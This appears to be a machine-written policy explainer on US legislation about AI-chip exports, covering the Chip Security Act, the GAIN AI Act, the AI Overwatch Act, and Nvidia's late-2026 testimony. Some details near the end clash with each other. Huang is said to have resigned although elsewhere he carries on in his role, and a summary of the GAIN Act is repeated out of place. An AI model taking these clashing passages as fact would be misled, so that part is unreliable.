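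Audits can be fooled. In one recent smuggling case, the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels between machines, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. An inspector who counts boxes could miss this, but a dummy server could not produce a real chip's signature. The blogger Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the House text calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, which could give a buyer time to prepare. Commerce could fix this by requiring short-notice visits in its rule.

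The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to add work for ten full-time employees at BIS, costing $12 million through 2031. They would write regulations, process applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate includes no new inspectors abroad, so exporters, buyers or auditors they hire would presumably do most of the checking.

### The industry's objections and the replies

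The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said in November that when he discussed the technical questions with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine's questions about it. Foster is a sponsor of the bill, and he was describing a remark in a meeting rather than an engineering assessment. Still, the principle of the check is simple, and later versions of the bill let Commerce accept audits wherever the technology falls short. Nobody has shown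 publicly how often the check would fail or raise false alarms across hundreds of thousands of chips.

A second worry is that any new function in a chip gives hackers something to attack. Even the first bills required Commerce to study whether stronger mechanisms would introduce vulnerabilities, and the June amendment bars Commerce from requiring anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. A location check can be fairly simple, because the chip only has to sign a number and doesn't need access to the customer's data. The risk depends on how well Nvidia or another designer builds it. A rushed design could be dangerous, so the industry has a fair argument for allowing a year rather than 180 days.

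Foreign buyers may not trust such assurances. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20 chip, citing calls in Congress for tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors. A year later Beijing called the effort to add this and two other chip bills to the defense bill a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The ban on kill switches is Congress's best available reply, because it rules out the function foreign governments would fear most. It may not persuade China, which has its own reasons to steer companies toward Huawei. Buyers in friendly countries who distrust the software could accept audits instead.

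The remaining objection is commercial. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that lawmakers should leave chip measures out of the defense bill to avoid harming the industry. Customers could in theory turn to Chinese suppliers that impose no checks. FDD Action cites an estimate by Chris McGuire, a former US official, that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and will be seventeen times by 2027. If this estimate is roughly right, few buyers would give up Nvidia's chips to avoid a location check, at least for now.

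Huizenga's June amendment would also let Commerce waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if its other export control powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips that aren't covered by the rules. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. The budget office expects the bill to lead to more license denials but does not say how many. Companies that don't need a license would still have to supply information on request, and the office puts their costs at less than $214 million a year.

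In June 2026, a group of companies that track international shipments of sensitive technology endorsed the bill (Perlo, 2026, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, NBC News). GeoComply, which sells location checks, predicts in a report with ASF that location verification would probably become the main way to monitor chips. These companies know the technology well, but they would profit from a law that requires exporters to buy it, so their claims about cost and reliability need independent testing.

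### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips' performance across several data centers. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software can also indicate which country the chips are in, but would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it was expanding its export control and national security programs (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify before Congress that week. Software that can indicate which country a chip is in makes it harder for the industry to argue that location checks are infeasible. Opponents of the bill can also now argue that Nvidia, the market leader, is already acting and needs no mandate. But Nvidia can change its programs at any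 time, and they do not bind AMD or any other chip designer.

Foster wants to go beyond the Chip Security Act with a bill he plans to introduce in 2027, which would require a license to operate an advanced chip. The system would verify the license before the chip could connect. Unlike a location check, this could stop a smuggled chip from being useful. It would also come close to the kill switch that Huizenga's bill texts rule out, so Foster may find it much harder to win the industry's cooperation or another unanimous vote.

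## The GAIN AI Act and the fight over chip rules in the defense bills

The GAIN AI Act would regulate who may buy AI chips, while the Chip Security Act concerns chips that have already left the United States. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led the GAIN AI Act with Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. Before selling AI chips to China or another country of concern, a company would have to offer them to American buyers and certify to BIS that it was not keeping any American customer waiting. The Senate passed the measure in October 2025 as part of the annual defense bill, but negotiators removed it two months later. By December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put three other chip bills into the next defense bill.

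### One order under the GAIN AI Act

Banks introduced the most developed version, the *GAIN AI Act of 2025*, on November 6, 2025, with Warren, Tom Cotton, Chuck Schumer, Dave McCormick and Chris Coons. Suppose this version were law and Nvidia wanted to sell 10,000 H200 chips to a company in Shenzhen.

Nvidia would first publish a notice and give Americans at least 15 business days to ask for the chips. If an American university asked for 500, Nvidia would have to give it preference, provided the university took "material steps" to complete the purchase within another 15 business days. Together, the two periods could take six weeks. If several Americans wanted the same chips, Nvidia would presumably choose among them, because the bill bars federal officials from doing so.

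Nvidia could then apply for a license to export the other 9,500. It would have to certify that it had no backlog of American orders for the H200, or for a comparable chip that uses much the same production process or supplies. It would also have to certify that it could not reasonably foresee the sale causing such a backlog, or cutting critical production capacity for Americans, in the next 12 months, and that it was not giving foreign buyers better prices or terms. BIS would have to deny any application that lacked the certification, and it could still deny one that had it.

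The backlog test is the strictest part. The university can claim only chips that are on offer, but an overdue American order for a different chip from the same production lines could stop the whole sale. When chips are scarce, this would come close to a ban. But the bill counts only documented orders that the seller cannot fill within standard lead times, so an American customer could not block an export just because it wants chips sooner.

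The certification would also apply if the Shenzhen company bought the chips through a subsidiary in Malaysia, but not if a Malaysian cloud company bought them and rented them to the Shenzhen company. It would also do little about smuggling, because smugglers don't apply for licenses.

### What changed between September and November 2025

Banks and Warren's original amendment to the defense bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2025) that September, was broader. It would have required a license for advanced chips going anywhere outside three groups of favored countries. Sellers would have had to disclose the price and quantity of each planned sale to a country of concern, and BIS would have set up a website where Americans could see the details and put in requests. The amendment also included a declaration that Commerce should deny licenses for the most powerful chips, starting at a processing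 performance of 4,800, less than a third of the H200's. Moolenaar filed a similar amendment to the House defense bill with the Rules Committee.

Under the September text, the certification applied to sales to countries under a US arms embargo and to any country that American intelligence agencies believed was hosting, or intended to host, an embargoed country's military or intelligence facility. This could have included American partners, depending on the agencies' findings. The November bill instead uses a fixed list of countries in two existing export control groups, plus Hong Kong and Macau. It requires licenses only for buyers that are in those places or have their headquarters or ultimate parent there. It also lets sellers keep customers' names, contract terms and prices out of the public notice.

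The November bill added a benefit for American cloud companies. A "trusted United States person" could ship chips to its own data centers abroad without certain licenses, as long as the country was not on the list and the company kept ownership and control of the chips once they were running. To qualify, a company would have to meet standards that Commerce would write, including these:

- It must have physical security, cybersecurity and other measures to prevent diversion.
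- It may not place most of its total AI computing power outside the United States.
- Entities based in countries of concern may own no more than 10 percent of it.
- It must undergo an annual audit or provide an annual attestation.

Moolenaar's House bill of October 31, 2025 contains a similar exemption. The exemption could have replaced case-by-case licensing with a single designation for companies building in the Gulf. But none of the listed standards requires a company to check who rents its chips, so any limits on remote access would have depended on what else Commerce wrote into the rules. The choice between an audit and an attestation also leaves the same weakness as in the Chip Security Act.

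### The arguments over putting American buyers first

Supporters presented the bill as help for American buyers. Banks called it "simply an American first amendment", and Warren said small businesses and startups should not have to wait in line behind China's technology giants, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). According to the bill's September text, Americans were waiting many months for the latest chips while production for embargoed countries used up capacity.

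There was also a security argument. MacKenzie, in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, wrote for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that Nvidia was developing a chip for China, the B30A, that was more powerful than the H20 and the H100. Members who wanted to keep such chips out of China could do so more easily through a rule about American customers than by asking Republicans to vote for a ban that Trump might oppose.

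Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, and that the bill was trying "to solve a problem that does not exist", according to Malaya's *Nvidia says GAIN AI Act would restrict competition* (2025). But if Nvidia was right, it could have certified that it had no backlog and kept selling. The company had a better argument about future shortages. Chip production depends on outside factories, and a regulator could decide after an unexpected shortage that the seller should have foreseen it, as Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) points out.

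Brookings also doubted that chips were the main constraint. It quoted Amazon's chief executive and Microsoft's chief financial officer, who had told investors in October 2025 that they were short of electrical power. The shortage would lead fewer Americans to claim chips meant for China, at least until new power plants opened. Another objection was that public notices would lower prices by revealing impending deals to competitors. This applies well to the September amendment, but the November bill protects prices and customers' names.

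Nvidia and CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* both compared the bill to the Biden administration's diffusion rule. The comparison was fair in September, when the amendment would have required licenses for much of the world. It is less convincing for a bill that does not apply to most countries and makes it easier for American cloud companies to build abroad.

White House adviser David Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop the GAIN AI Act. According to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), the administration feared that the measure would undermine its strategy of flooding world markets with American chips and conflict with recent deals to sell chips to China. The act would clearly have conflicted with the China deals, but it would have affected sales to allies much less.

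Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest buyers of chips, supported the bill despite Nvidia's opposition. Microsoft did so publicly, while officials at Amazon's cloud business told Senate staff privately, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in Reuters' *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports*. The AI company Anthropic was also in favor, while Meta and Google had taken no position. Reuters could not verify the report. Amazon and Microsoft had an interest in the bill because they compete with Chinese companies for chips and would have been natural candidates for trusted status.

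### The Senate passes it and negotiators remove it

Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, put GAIN into his manager's amendment, a package of changes to the defense bill. The Senate passed the bill 77 to 20 on October 9, 2025. Taipei Times (2025) called this a setback for the industry. But senators were voting on the whole bill, and Washington Technology described the amendments in the package as noncontroversial, so the count shows little about how many would have voted for GAIN alone.

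The House had passed its own defense bill without GAIN, so the two chambers' negotiators had to decide whether to include it. On November 20, Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) reported that White House officials were urging members to reject GAIN. In December the negotiators left it out before the final text came to a vote, so no member had to vote openly against putting American customers first.

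After Trump allowed H200 sales to China that month, members of Congress who had tried to make such sales conditional on American demand began to focus on which chips China could buy at all.

### The AI Overwatch Act and the Republican dispute

Brian Mast, the House Foreign Affairs chairman, responded with the AI Overwatch Act. It would require licenses for chips above one level of power, ban exports of chips above a second, higher level to countries of concern, and let Congress block a license by joint resolution. The committee approved it in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*.

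The week before, Sacks had shared a post that accused "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff of orchestrating the bill to limit the president's options in dealing with China, and added "Correct". Mast, who had 15 Republican cosponsors, replied that he was building on Trump's own restrictions. He wrote that Sacks was free to advise selling H200s to China, but "I advise the opposite." Huizenga alleged that people were being paid to criticize the bill online.

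Few Republicans on the committee sided with Sacks. Andy Barr of Kentucky and Rich McCormick of Georgia voted no without explaining why at the meeting. Darrell Issa of California, who voted present, worried that Congress would become a regulator and that its review could hold up chip production. He suggested moving the review to the start of the licensing process.

Republicans were willing to limit the president's policy, but they voted down a Democratic amendment declaring that H200 sales to China endangered national security. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, would have preferred a ban on H200 sales. He supported the bill because it would delay those sales and, by his account, stop sales of the newer Blackwell chips for at least two years.

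Mast modeled the review on the one for arms sales. Under that process, the president can veto a joint resolution blocking a sale, and Congress then needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him. In 2019, Trump vetoed three resolutions that would have blocked arms sales involving Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and the Senate failed to override him. The review would therefore give Congress information and time, but Congress could rarely stop a license that a president was determined to grant.

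### Three bills for the 2027 defense bill

The Armed Services committees approved their versions of the 2027 defense bill in June 2026, by 44 votes to 12 in the House and 18 to 9 in the Senate, according to MeriTalk. In July, Banks announced that he had secured a place for AI Overwatch in the Senate bill and said it would reinforce President Trump's policy (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The manager's amendment would also include the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, according to a news report republished by his office (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

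The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all three as separate bills, and Huizenga had offered the Chip Security Act as an amendment to the defense bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) noted that by mid-October the full House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's had only passed committee. The Senate's chip package was therefore still a proposal, and its fate again depended on negotiations between the chambers.

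*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) described the bills as they stood on December 4. AI Overwatch would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in data centers abroad, a provision that Senator Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania supported.

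The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing in China of chipmaking equipment from suppliers such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and give partner countries 150 days to align their own controls. Negotiators had already softened it, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing an outright ban. ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

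Nvidia had less to lose from a Blackwell ban. It had told investors to expect no revenue from China and had stopped selling H200s there under license, though it still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the latest quarter. The package also leaves out GAIN's requirement to serve American customers first.

Warren, who supports all three bills, said that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Huizenga's June version of the Chip Security Act would not guarantee this, because Commerce could accept audits or attestations instead.

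### Megaspeed and the December hearing

The package still needed approval from Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. Meanwhile, Nvidia had become the subject of a scandal, with Congress looking into its sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and the possible diversion of its chips to China. Federal investigators were also examining whether anyone had unlawfully rerouted chips, according to *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026).

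The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to give US buyers priority before exporting advanced AI chips to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included the measure in its version of the defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2026, which it passed in October 2025. Supporters said it would keep American companies from waiting for chips while foreign competitors received them. Nvidia opposed it, arguing that its sales abroad did not deprive US customers of chips and that the rule would restrict competition. Congress left the measure out of the final defense bill in December 2025.

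Huang gave closed-door interviews to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Select Committee on December 1, and testified publicly to Scott's committee for three hours on December 3. He apologized for his conduct and said he now believed that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). He added that the supply chain was very complicated. His admission will make it hard for the industry to argue that location checks would have nothing to detect, though it can still dispute their cost and reliability.

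Both parties were harsh but placed the blame differently. Scott asked whether "supposedly American companies" could handle sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight", according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Warren said the main questions were how Huang had put security at risk for profit "and why our government let him do that". Some members wanted to subpoena Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who is due to appear before the committee on December 17.

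Banks brought up the previous year's defeat. He told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, and asked, "now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall the comment, according to Faisal.

Scott had endorsed the chip measures that morning, shortly before the hearing began. It was the first time he had signaled support for them, according to Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Huang's testimony therefore cannot have persuaded him, though the preceding weeks of scandal may have. Most of the support for the measures came earlier, since the three bills had reached the Senate package in July, four months before Huang resigned.

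### Where the bill stood in early December

Scott's approval was the last one the package needed, according to Faisal. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills, and Bloomberg reported that they could release the final defense bill within days. Both chambers would then have to vote on it.

Trump's comments on the day of the hearing were about the investigation of Nvidia, which he said should be "strong, tough, and concise". He wrote that Huang should be allowed to carry on with his work if it found nothing important. In November his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). A congressional review of H200 licenses might contradict Bessent's position, though a ban on Blackwells would not.

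Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects Trump to sign almost anything in the defense bill, because Trump wants more military spending and money for the war with Iran. Trump did veto the annual defense bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing and expected concessions along the way. Congress never sent GAIN to Trump, and until leaders release the final text, negotiators can still weaken or remove any of the three bills.
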